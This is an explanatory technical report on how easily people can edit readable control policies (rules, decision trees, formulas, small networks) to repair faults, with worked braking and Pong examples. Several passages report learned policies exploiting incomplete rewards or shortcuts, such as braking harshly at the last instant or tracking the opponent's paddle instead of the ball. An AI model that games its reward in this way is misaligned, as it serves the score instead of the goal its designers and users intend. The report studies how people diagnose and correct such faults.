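# Repairing readable control policies: how easily people can edit rules and formulas to correct an AI's behaviour

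## What it takes to repair a control policy by hand

A control policy is the part of an AI system that turns what the system observes into an action. For example, it determines when a driver-assistance system brakes the car, or which button a game-playing program presses next. Engineers write some policies themselves, but for harder tasks they usually have a computer learn the policy by trial and error. Learned policies sometimes behave in ways that nobody intended. Someone can then retrain the policy with a better objective or better examples, which takes time and may not remove the fault, or edit the policy by hand, much as a programmer fixes a bug. Rules, decision trees and formulas are broadly suited to editing by hand and neural networks are not, as most people assume, but the reasons people give for this are often wrong.

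### Policies, rewards and training

A policy π is a function from states to actions, written a = π(s). The *state* is the description of the situation that the policy receives, and the *action* is whatever the policy can command. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state could be the car's speed and the gap to the obstacle, and the action could be to brake or not. "Brake if the gap is under 20 metres" is then a complete one-line policy. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same example, with location and speed in the state and acceleration or braking as actions. Textbooks often allow some randomness and let π(a | s) stand for the probability of action a in state s.

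A *reward* is a number that the agent (the system that acts) receives after each action, and it defines the goal. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that search for a policy with a high total reward. In the cycle that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the agent observes a state, applies an action, and then observes the next state and the reward. The learning algorithm uses many such records to adjust the policy, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of the rewards R over the time steps t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

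Most of the strongest learned policies are *neural networks*. Each artificial neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, often max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives the action. Training changes the weights in small steps towards higher reward, and nobody has to understand what a particular weight is for.

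### Why trained policies go wrong

Training improves a policy's score on the reward as written, which may leave out part of the goal. If the car's reward counts only journey time and collisions, and not passengers' comfort, a policy that brakes at the last instant with full force scores at least as well as one that brakes gently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the whole demand for interpretable models to such mismatches between the formal objective and the consequences people face once the model is in use. His example is a hiring algorithm, which should respect ethics and law as well as raise productivity, but whose designers typically cannot optimise for ethics or legality directly.

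The other common cause is a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanied success in training but isn't what matters for the task. If every obstacle in the training runs was a lorry with its brake lights on, a policy that brakes for red lights would score perfectly until it met an unlit obstacle. Lipton recounts a similar medical case, in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) repaired both kinds of fault in Atari policies. One policy played a submarine game that gives no reward for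 rescuing divers, and the other played Pong and partly followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

The training score does not reveal the fault in either case. If the reward is incomplete, the bad behaviour may score highest, and a correct repair can lower the score. If the policy relies on a shortcut, the score stays high until the correlation it depends on no longer holds. The term *suboptimal behaviour* therefore has to cover behaviour that either scores worse or serves the intended goal worse than what the policy could achieve in the same setting.

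### The four jobs of a repair

*Editability* here means how easy it is to locate a fault, express the correction, confine its effect and check the result. This division into four jobs is this report's own, and it is useful mainly because one job can be trivial and another nearly impossible for the same policy.

Locating a fault means finding the part of the policy that produced the bad action. A decision tree makes this easy in principle, since each state follows exactly one path of yes-or-no tests from the root to a leaf, the end point that holds the action. The fault lies somewhere on that path or in the state description itself, which is a harder problem. It helps if each test means something to a person. Lipton calls this property decomposability and gives the example of a tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

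To express the correction, a person must write the wanted behaviour in terms available to the policy. If the car's state includes speed and gap but not the condition of the road, no edit to the rules can make the car brake earlier only on ice. Kohler and colleagues likewise note that a policy in their submarine game cannot use the oxygen level if the state description omits it.

An edit should also change behaviour only in the situations it was meant for. The degree to which it does this is its *locality*. When an edit breaks behaviour that worked before, software engineers call this a *regression*.

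Checking means running the changed policy again, both on the situations that prompted the edit and on others that nobody looked at while making it (a *held-out test*). In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) shorten tree policies step by step and run the policy again after every cut. They keep a cut only if it passes a non-inferiority test, a statistical test that the new version is not worse than the old by more than a set margin. Their edits simplify policies that already work, so the old return is a sensible baseline. It may not be one for a repair, since the old return could be calculated from the same reward that left the goal out.

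### Readable does not mean editable

People who favour rules and trees usually appeal to readability, and Lipton gave the most widely used definition of it. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Later writers have tended to drop his warning that, by this standard, no family of models is inherently readable, and a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that "reasonable time" could mean the time to read the whole model or the time to use it, since a large tree may take an hour to read and five seconds to use. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to control policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They approximate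 the effort of using a policy by the time it takes to compute one action, and the effort of reading all of it by its size in bytes.

One of the programs they print shows how far simulatability can be from editability. It steers a toy car that has to rock its way out of a valley. From position p and velocity v the program computes three scores, and the highest one decides the action:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
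- coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is standing still at p = −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. Anyone can work this out with a calculator, but correcting a mistake is harder. Suppose the car coasts in a state where it should push right. Six of the nine numbers determine the scores for those two actions. Changing almost any of the six can make the car push right there, but it also shifts the comparison between the two scores in states where the car was already doing fine. The numbers also have no fixed meaning that would guide the choice of which to change. Lipton points out that the weights of a linear model can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

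A more formal approach measures how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees (strictly, a slightly more general class of diagrams), single neurons and multilayer networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows an algorithm that fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The coNP-, Σ₂ᵖ- and #P-complete problems are believed to be at least as hard.

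| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to flip it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs force it, whatever the others are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that forces it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

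Some of these questions come up in any repair. Asking whether certain inputs force an action checks a rule ("does the car always brake below ten metres?"), and counting cases shows how many an edit affects. Kohler and colleagues (2024) cite the result as showing that such questions can be answered in polynomial time for trees but not for multilayer networks. That is slightly too strong, because finding the smallest set of inputs that forces an action is NP-complete even for trees. One of the questions is easier to answer for a single neuron than for a tree, and another is harder.

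The proofs concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not offer their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. A computer can answer the polynomial-time questions about a tree with 50,000 leaves, even though no person could read it. So the complexity result is mostly relevant to checking a correction and confining its effects, while simulatability is mostly relevant to locating the fault. Neither addresses how to express the correction, which is where the form of the policy can matter most.

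### A braking rule, repaired three ways

Suppose the car first detects the obstacle from far away, reacts instantly, and, once it starts braking, slows at a constant 5 m/s² until it stops. From speed v it takes v/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres.

The original policy is "brake if the gap is under 20 m". It works as long as the stopping distance, v²/10, is at most 20 m, which allows speeds up to √200, or about 14.1 m/s (51 km/h). Above that speed the car hits the obstacle. The fault is easy to find because the policy contains only one number, and that number doesn't depend on speed.

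A natural patch adds a case for fast driving: "brake if the gap is under 40 m and the speed exceeds 15 m/s". A test at 18 m/s would pass. But between 14.1 and 15 m/s, the old rule still applies and the car needs more than 20 m to stop. Above 20 m/s, it needs more than 40 m. The two round numbers in the patch each leave a range of speeds at which the policy fails. Adding more cases would narrow these ranges, but each new case would add another threshold that could be wrong.

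Replacing the constant with the formula for braking distance, so that the rule becomes "brake if the gap is under v²/10", repairs the policy at every speed. The table gives the outcome at four speeds. Its last column shows the results for "brake if the gap is under 2v", a rule that a single neuron can represent.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Under 20 m | With the patch | Under v²/10 | Under 2v |
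|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| 14.5 | 21.0 | hits at 3.2 m/s | hits at 3.2 m/s | stops | stops |
| 18 | 32.4 | hits at 11.1 m/s | stops | stops | stops |
| 25 | 62.5 | hits at 20.6 m/s | hits at 15.0 m/s | stops | hits at 11.2 m/s |

The patch is worse than it looks in the table. A policy in the strict sense maps only the current state to an action. It does not record that the car was already braking, so the assumption that braking continues to a standstill does not hold. A car travelling at 18 m/s starts to brake 40 m from the obstacle and slows to 15 m/s over 9.9 m, which leaves a gap of 30.1 m. The speed no longer exceeds 15 m/s and the gap is not under 20 m, so neither rule applies and the brakes release. The car continues at 15 m/s until the gap reaches 20 m, then brakes again, but it needs 22.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. The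 same happens from every speed between 15 and 20 m/s. Each rule looks fine on its own. The fault arises when control passes from one to the other, and only a rerun of the whole manoeuvre is likely to expose it.

The formula has no handover, but it also changes braking at low speeds, where nothing was wrong. At 10 m/s, the old policy braked 20 m out and the new one waits until 10 m, which removes a safety margin. With half a second's delay, the car would now travel 5 m too far. "Brake if the gap is under 20 m or under v²/10" keeps the old behaviour at low speeds and still fixes the high speeds, though at high speeds it also needs some allowance for delay.

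### The same rule as a neuron

A single artificial neuron could control a car's brakes using two inputs, the speed v and the gap g. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of zero, it computes 2v − g, and the car brakes when the result is above zero. This is the rule "brake if the gap is under 2v", and it is safe as long as 2v is at least v²/10, which holds up to 20 m/s.

This neuron is as readable as any rule in the example, since its weight of 2 means a two-second gap. It is also easy to edit. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes the rule safe up to 30 m/s, but it then brakes 30 m out at 10 m/s, when 10 m would be enough. The neuron cannot express v²/10 with these inputs because it only forms weighted sums. If v² is supplied as an input with a weight of 0.1, a single neuron can express the exact formula.

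Editing becomes harder when several units contribute to one decision. Suppose three units compute max(0, v), max(0, v − 10) and max(0, v − 20), and the car brakes when the gap is smaller than the first plus twice the second plus twice the third. This small network matches the stopping distance at 10, 20 and 30 m/s and lies slightly above it in between, so it is safe up to 30 m/s. An engineer who wants earlier braking only between 10 and 20 m/s might raise the middle unit's weight from 2 to 3. This increases the braking distance at 15 m/s from 25 to 30 m, but it also causes an unintended increase at 25 m/s, from 65 to 80 m, because the middle unit stays active at every speed above 10 m/s. Adjusting the third weight can offset part of the unintended increase, but no value restores the old distances everywhere above 20 m/s.

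With three units, a person can still work all this out on paper, but the general case is hard even with two. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied models that vote on a decision. They proved that finding the smallest change that flips the decision takes polynomial time for one linear model but is NP-complete for two voting together. Roughly, one model can test whether a weighted sum is at least some target and the other whether it is at most the target, so together they test whether the sum equals the target, a classic hard problem. Keeping the individual models small does not help in general, so Bassan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the aggregation itself. With a small, fixed number of decision trees, most of the same questions can still be answered in polynomial time. The difficulty matters when there are dozens of inputs,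 but not when there are only two, such as speed and gap.

Recent work on language models, which are far larger than most controllers, fits this picture. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that individual neurons are mostly legible, against the older view that they mix unrelated concepts. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in one open model have a single or dominant role, and that a short description of a neuron was usually enough to predict when it would fire. But a great many neurons take part in each output. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons must stay active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in a model's prediction error to 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest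 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tried the equivalent of an edit and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

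## How readable policies are produced

People rarely write a readable policy for a hard task from scratch. They usually train a neural network and then fit a tree to its decisions, or search over trees, rules or programs. The choice of method affects later repairs because it determines the policy's length, which quantities its tests can use, and how much of it came from someone who understood the task.

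### Imitating a trained network

A trained neural policy can serve as an *oracle*, which returns an action for any given state. An engineer can run the oracle, record the states it encounters and the actions it returns, and fit a decision tree to these pairs. This is a form of *distillation*, which means fitting one model to copy the outputs of another.

Training a tree on a recording of the oracle's behaviour fails because the recording contains only states that the oracle reaches. If the oracle always brakes the car in good time, no recorded state has the car 5 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s. A tree that brakes slightly late will end up there, with no training data on what to do next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the tree errs with probability ε in the states that the oracle visits,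 it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a run of T steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of 100 steps could contain ten mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round records the oracle controlling the system and fits a policy to its actions. In every later round, the newest policy controls the system, and the oracle labels each state the policy reaches with the action the oracle would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier ones and fits a new policy to all of them. After the last round, it returns the policy that did best on validation runs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the labelling to asking an expert whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should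 have been. A neural oracle can label thousands of states in seconds, whereas a human expert would tire quickly.

DAgger reduces the worst case from T² to T if the oracle can recover from any single mistake with little loss. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, as a crash does, the worst case remains T².

### Counting costly mistakes more

Plain DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add a weight for how much a disagreement could cost. Many oracles come with a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the oracle from then on. V(s) is the same total when the oracle chooses the first action too. The weight of a state is

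w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

or the loss from the worst available action. On an empty road, coasting might be worth 100 and braking 99, so the weight is 1. Just before an obstacle, braking might be worth 90 and coasting −110, so the weight is 200. Bastani and colleagues call DAgger with this weighting Q-DAgger. Their method for trees, VIPER, draws a fresh training set from the recorded states in each round, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so the second state would turn up 200 times as often as the first. It passes this set to CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree by repeatedly picking the test that best separates the examples. CART itself needs no change. The mathematical guarantee for Q-DAgger does not carry over to trees, however, so VIPER is a heuristic.

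Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor to show why counting disagreements can mislead. The oracle walks left and, at one cell, steps down to collect a reward. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the oracle only in that cell but collects nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end. Counting disagreements favours the first policy, but adding up lost reward favours the second. The weight w(s) is only an upper bound on the lost reward, because it is calculated from the worst action, whichever action the tree would take. Weighting disagreements by w(s) would not help in this corridor, because stepping down in the wrong cell ends the run with nothing, which makes the weight the same almost everywhere.

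On Pong, VIPER did produce a smaller tree than DAgger. Given seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, it needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. A tree of 769 nodes is still far too long to read, and a tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and the size is acceptable for that purpose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees also fall short of the best available trade-off between size and performance.

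### INTERPRETER: trees short enough to print

Kohler and colleagues designed their INTERPRETER algorithm for human readers, so it limits the size of the tree from the start. For Atari games it begins with an *object-centric state*, a list of named objects and their coordinates in place of the pixels. It then goes through five steps:

1. Mask the idle features, meaning numbers in the state that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. In the submarine game Seaquest this leaves 54 features out of 172.
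2. Add the difference of every pair of remaining features as a new feature. For 54 features there are 1,431 differences. For 172 there would be 14,706, and without the masking step the largest games exhausted the computer's memory.
3. Run the DAgger loop, by default for ten rounds of 10,000 time steps each. In every round, use CART to fit a tree with at most K leaves, and so at most 2K − 1 nodes.
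4. Let all the trees play, and keep the one with the highest reward.
5. Print that tree as nested if-else statements in Python, and merge redundant branches.

The differences in step 2 make short trees possible. Much of Pong depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. With differences available, a tree can check this with a single test of whether ball height minus paddle height is greater than zero. An ordinary tree can only compare one height at a time with a fixed number. If each combination of ball height and paddle height is a point in a square, the ordinary tree cuts the square into rectangles, but the true boundary is the diagonal, so each rectangle that the diagonal crosses is wrong on one side of it. If both heights are spread evenly, a tree with L leaves misjudges at least 1/(2L) of the square, so an error of one percent requires at least 50 leaves. The remaining errors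 lie where the ball and paddle are nearly level and a small movement decides the point. The difference test is also easier to edit. To make the paddle react sooner, a person changes one constant instead of every threshold used to approximate the diagonal.

INTERPRETER's differences always use the weights 1 and −1, so a single test cannot express even the two-second braking rule, "gap under 2v". The algorithm also pairs features without regard to meaning. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences stay easy to understand because they represent things like distances. That is true of ball and paddle positions, but their printed Seaquest program also subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height, and a program for fertilising maize subtracts the days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. These tests are easy to compute, but it is much harder to say what they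 are for, and so what a better threshold would be.

INTERPRETER uses Q-DAgger when the oracle supplies Q values and the actions are discrete, but Kohler and colleagues found no gain over plain DAgger on Pong or on simple control tasks. They suggest that their oracles' Q values may be poor, or that difference tests and the limit on leaves already keep the trees short. Their weighting may also be a reason, since they subtract the minimum Q value from the average Q value, whereas VIPER subtracts it from V. If three actions have Q values of 10, 0 and 0, VIPER's weight is 10 and theirs is 3.3. If the values are 10, 10 and 0, VIPER's weight is still 10 but theirs rises to 6.7. Their version therefore gives less weight to a state with only one safe action than to a state with two.

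A more basic problem with repairing policies made by imitation is that the tree inherits the oracle's faults, including any shortcuts and the neglect of any goal that the reward left out, and can add faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues found a position where one extracted tree lost but the original network played correctly. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), the extracted tree performs poorly if no tree approximates the oracle well.

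### Training a tree directly

Reinforcement learning usually improves a neural network by following gradients, which show how a tiny change in each weight would affect the outcome. A yes-or-no test gives no useful gradient, because moving its threshold from 20 m to 20.1 m leaves the action unchanged in nearly every state and flips it in the few states between the two values.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, build on *differentiable decision trees*, which replace each test with a smooth one:

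y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the state, w holds one weight per feature, b is the threshold and α sets the steepness. For the test "gap under 20 m" with α = 1, a gap of 19 m gives 0.73, or "mostly yes", so the state goes partly down both branches. Such a tree has gradients, but nobody can follow a path through it, since every node mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to the action. To harden the tree, Paleja and colleagues keep a single feature at each node and round the result to yes or no. During training, the program chooses actions with the rounded tests but computes gradients as if the tests were still smooth (the straight-through trick). The finished policy is an ordinary decision tree, except that each leaf holds probabilities for several actions, which a training penalty concentrates on a few. Leaves with one fixed action would be easier to read, but trees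 with them did not train as well.

Large trees are easier to train than small ones, so Paleja and colleagues train a large tree and shorten it afterwards. Their *contextual pruning* removes branches that no state can reach. If the car's speed never exceeds 50 m/s, the program can delete a test for speeds over 60. If a test higher up the same branch has already found that the gap is under 10 m, a test for a gap under 20 m is redundant. The shortened tree behaves exactly like the original, whereas Ringer and Tokio's pruning allows small changes within a statistical margin.

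To keep a policy readable, people have to supply suitable features and actions. Paleja and colleagues worked with Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, and gave their decision tree high-level yes-or-no features, such as what each player holds. The tree's actions are whole tasks, like "get an onion", and a separate planner works out the individual moves. These choices keep the tree small and its terms familiar, so a player can change it in a graphical editor. However, if the AI cook takes a bad route to the onions, the fault lies in the planner, and editing the tree won't fix it.

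### Filling in a human-written sketch

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), a person first writes a *sketch*, a small grammar that fixes the general form of the program and leaves the details open. The sketch for a simulated racing car allows any number of if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Such a controller adds up three terms, each multiplied by a constant called a gain: the current distance from a target, the sum of those distances over recent readings, and the latest change in the reading. A search algorithm then has to find the conditions, the gains and which sensors to use.

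Searching for high reward alone worked poorly because reward can jump irregularly between similar programs. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural oracle and look for the program whose actions most closely match the oracle's. They start from the best of a pool of candidates. Each round adds situations that the current program encountered, lists structurally similar programs with the shorter ones first, tunes their constants, and keeps the closest match. The search ends when the reward stops improving. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) accordingly classes the method as imitation through DAgger. The method works only if the sketch permits a program that can mimic the network, as *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) states.

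One program produced this way controls acceleration. It uses two of the 29 sensors and has two branches with identical gains (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79). The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. Someone who wants the car to be more cautious off the centre line can see at once that 0.40 is the number to lower. This is clear because a person had decided in advance, in the sketch, that each branch would hold a target.

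### Networks built to turn into rules

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a neural network that can be rewritten as logic rules. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, in which a statement is an OR of several ANDs: "brake if (A and B) or (C and not D)". The network has one layer of AND nodes followed by one layer of OR nodes. Inputs run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node in its basic form computes

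y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Setting δ to 1 makes an AND node and setting it to −1 makes an OR node. For example, with two inputs and both weights at 6, the AND node has β = −6. Two true inputs give 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. One true and one false input give −6, which is false. In the OR node β is +6, so a single true input is enough. A negative weight acts as "not".

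Training starts with δ near zero, because the network may learn nothing if the logic applies at full strength from the start. Penalties added to the usual reinforcement-learning objective push the OR weights towards 0, 6 or −6, push the AND nodes towards clearly true or false outputs, and encourage exactly one action to be true at a time. After training, a program removes connections that do not affect behaviour, rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, removes anything no longer needed, and writes out the rules. For a small corridor in which one cell reverses the controls, the whole policy is two rules: go left in cell 1, and go right otherwise.

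Rounding can change the policy's behaviour. In one failed run, three conditions fed into the same action with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the condition with weight 0.76 held, the network left the action off. After rounding, all three weights were 6, so that condition was enough to switch the action on, in addition to another action that was already on. Such failures were rare in the task where Baugh and colleagues counted them, a corridor with doors. Of 32 training runs, six never learned the task, one failed at the rounding stage, and 25 produced working rules. In a taxi game, they could not get the network to learn from reward, so they distilled it from an ordinary network instead.

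For deterministic policies the translation also works in reverse, so a person can edit the rules and load them back into the network without retraining. The rules are only as readable as their terms. When the input is a grid of cells, an additional network generates the true-or-false terms, which have names like a_5 and a_8. The reader needs a separate definition of each term based on the original cells.

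### Programs written by language models

A language model trained on code can propose whole policies in Python, and a simulator can score them. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, start from a task description, a few lines of starter code and a scoring function. In each round, the system puts two high-scoring policies into a prompt, the model writes a version meant to improve on them, and the simulator runs it. The system saves good policies in a database and uses them in later prompts. It evolves ten separate populations in parallel to keep the search from settling too early. One run generated about 10,000 policies and took ten hours on a single graphics card.

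The best policy for swinging up a pendulum has one condition. If the angle θ from upright is under 0.5 radians, the torque is 5θ minus 0.9 times the angular velocity. Otherwise, the policy pushes at full strength in the direction of motion. A policy for catching a ball in a cup has several conditions that can never be met, because they test whether the cup is beyond 0.8 and the cup cannot move past 0.25. Only the score determines which programs survive, so code that does nothing can remain. Bosio and Mueller removed the unused conditions by hand before adding their own improvement.

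Language models are poor at guessing precise constants, so Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, use the model only for the policy's structure. Their program replaces every number in the generated code with a placeholder. A simple optimiser then tries random changes to the numbers and keeps those that raise the score. Tuning the numbers this way raised the reward for a four-legged walker from 62.1 to 181.3. All five published policies are under 35 lines.

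The listings give some reason to doubt Bosio and colleagues' claim that people can read, edit and debug these policies. The ball-in-cup policy checks whether the absolute value of a difference is greater than −12.071, which is always true. The threshold was presumably sensible before the optimiser changed it. Worse, the header of the policy for a running robot lists the first eight inputs as positions and the next nine as velocities, yet the code stores the fourth to sixth inputs under the name "vel". A person who trusted that name would look for the fault in the wrong place. The model wrote the names and comments, and the search does not check them.

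Work from 2026 changes what the model sees and can do. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) keeps the evolutionary loop and produces compact controllers, though their average reward is lower than that of neural policies. *REFLEX* (2026) adds a visual diagnosis of each failure, because scores and text logs often miss spatial errors. It also stores code snippets with the improvement each one brought. *Code to Control* (2026) describes a system that collects its own data and works out the goal while it writes the policy.

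In the most recent studies, coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) carry out the search. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) has an agent propose a change, implement it, run simulations and look for bottlenecks in the logs, without an evolutionary algorithm. Candidates must pass unit tests for collisions, deadlocks and computing time, and no language model runs once the policy is in use. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), the agent gets the environment's source code, so it can reason from the rules instead of discovering them by trial. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) applies the approach to cooperative games and gives the agent a ledger for recording its experiments. Tests and ledgers help whoever repairs the policy later, because they document what the policy was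 supposed to do and what the agent already tried.

A policy that scores higher during the search does not always do better in new episodes. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) ran ten searches on each of six standard control tasks and tested the winning policy from each search on new episodes. All ten policies had improved in four of the tasks, but six of the ten had got worse in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum.

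### What each route leaves to edit

All of these methods need a simulator and a reward or score. The table lists what else people supply.

| Route | Size of published examples | Supplied by people | What a person can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 3 to 9,757 nodes | state features | thresholds, leaves, added tests |
| INTERPRETER | 16 to 64 nodes | named objects, limit on leaves | the same, as Python code |
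| Differentiable tree | large, then pruned | yes-or-no features, errands, planner | the tree, in a graphical editor |
| Sketch | two branches, two sensors | grammar, controller type, targets | conditions, gains, the sketch itself |
| Neural DNF-MT | two rules in the smallest task | true-or-false inputs, or an encoder network | rules, which can return to the network |
| Language-model search | under 35 lines | task description, starter code | any line of the program |

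The sizes come from different tasks and are only a rough guide. The third column also understates the human contribution in places. Kohler and colleagues list INTERPRETER as needing only an oracle, but on Atari it also relies on an existing tool that extracts the named objects from the game's memory. Without those names, the printed program would be a list of comparisons between numbered inputs. Generally, the more a person put in beforehand, the more meaningful the policy's parts are to the next person, but the less that person can change without revising the features, the planner or the sketch.

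The methods also differ in whether an edit survives retraining. Rerunning VIPER or INTERPRETER produces a new tree from the same oracle, so the correction is lost. A sketch-based search could start from the edited program, but it would pull the program back towards the oracle's behaviour, including the fault. Language-model search can use the edited program as its new starter code, but the edit will last only if it raises the score. Baugh and colleagues suggest that edited rules could give a network a head start in further training, but leave testing this to future work.

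## Repairing decision trees and logic rules: worked cases

A decision tree sends every possible state to exactly one leaf, so a person can work out which states an edit will affect before running the policy. Kohler and colleagues printed an INTERPRETER program for Pong that is short enough to work through by hand. The program moves the right paddle, and the game's built-in opponent, "the enemy", moves the left one. In the table, x is the ball's horizontal position, and d is the distance of the program's paddle from the top of the screen minus the ball's, so d is negative when the paddle is above the ball. The program uses rescaled positions, so the thresholds are not in pixels.

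| Vertical gap d | Ball's position x | Further test | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −0.59 | x ≤ −0.61 | none | moves up |
| d ≤ −0.81 | x > −0.61 | none | moves down |
| −0.81 < d ≤ −0.59 | x > −0.61 | none | stays |
| d > −0.59 | x ≤ 0.05 | enemy's height ≤ 0.25 | moves down |
| d > −0.59 | x ≤ 0.05 | enemy's height > 0.25 | moves up |
| d > −0.43 | x > 0.05 | x minus ball's height > −0.20 | moves up |
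| any other d > −0.59 | x > 0.05 | none | stays |

### What each kind of edit changes

The simplest edit is to change a leaf's action. If the paddle should chase the ball sooner, a person can change "stays" to "moves down" in the third row. The paddle then moves down in every state that row covers and acts as before in all others.

The effect of moving a threshold depends on where it sits in the tree. Changing −0.81 to −0.70 makes the paddle move down when d lies between those two values and x is above −0.61, and it changes nothing else. Changing the threshold in the program's first test from −0.59 to −0.50 is harder to predict, because a person has to trace both branches. States with d between −0.59 and −0.50 now fall under the first three rows instead of the last four. If x is above 0.05, the paddle still stays still. If x is between −0.61 and 0.05, the paddle now stays still instead of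 moving up or down. If x is below −0.61, the paddle now always moves up, whereas before its move depended on the enemy.

Replacing the feature in a test changes the result only in states where the old and new features have values on opposite sides of the threshold. More generally, when an edit replaces a test q at one node with a test q′, the action in state s changes only if s reaches that node, q(s) differs from q′(s), and the two branches below the node give different actions for s.

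The order of the rows does not matter here because no state fits two of them, but it does matter in a list where the first matching rule decides the action. Swapping two neighbouring rules that give different actions changes the action in states that reach them and meet both conditions. A new rule at the top decides the action in every state that meets its condition. If the list already covers every state, the same rule at the bottom never runs, because an earlier rule always applies.

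The effects described above are immediate. Changing an action also leads the game into different states later, where unedited rules may perform badly, as happened with the braking patch.

### Pong: a shortcut through the enemy's paddle

The fault in the Pong program is its test on the height of the enemy's paddle. That paddle follows the ball, so during training its height was almost as informative as the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this shortcut by reading a decision tree, as they report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, called SCoBots, represent the game as named objects, compute relations such as the distances between them, and choose an action with a decision tree that VIPER extracts from a small network. In one Pong state, the path through the tree relied on the vertical distance between the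 two paddles and made little use of the ball.

To check the suspicion, Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The correlation was 99.6 percent (Kohler and colleagues put it at 99.9). The ball also flickers on screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable signal. Importance maps, the usual way of inspecting a neural policy, did not reveal the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's output, and here they marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for a sound policy.

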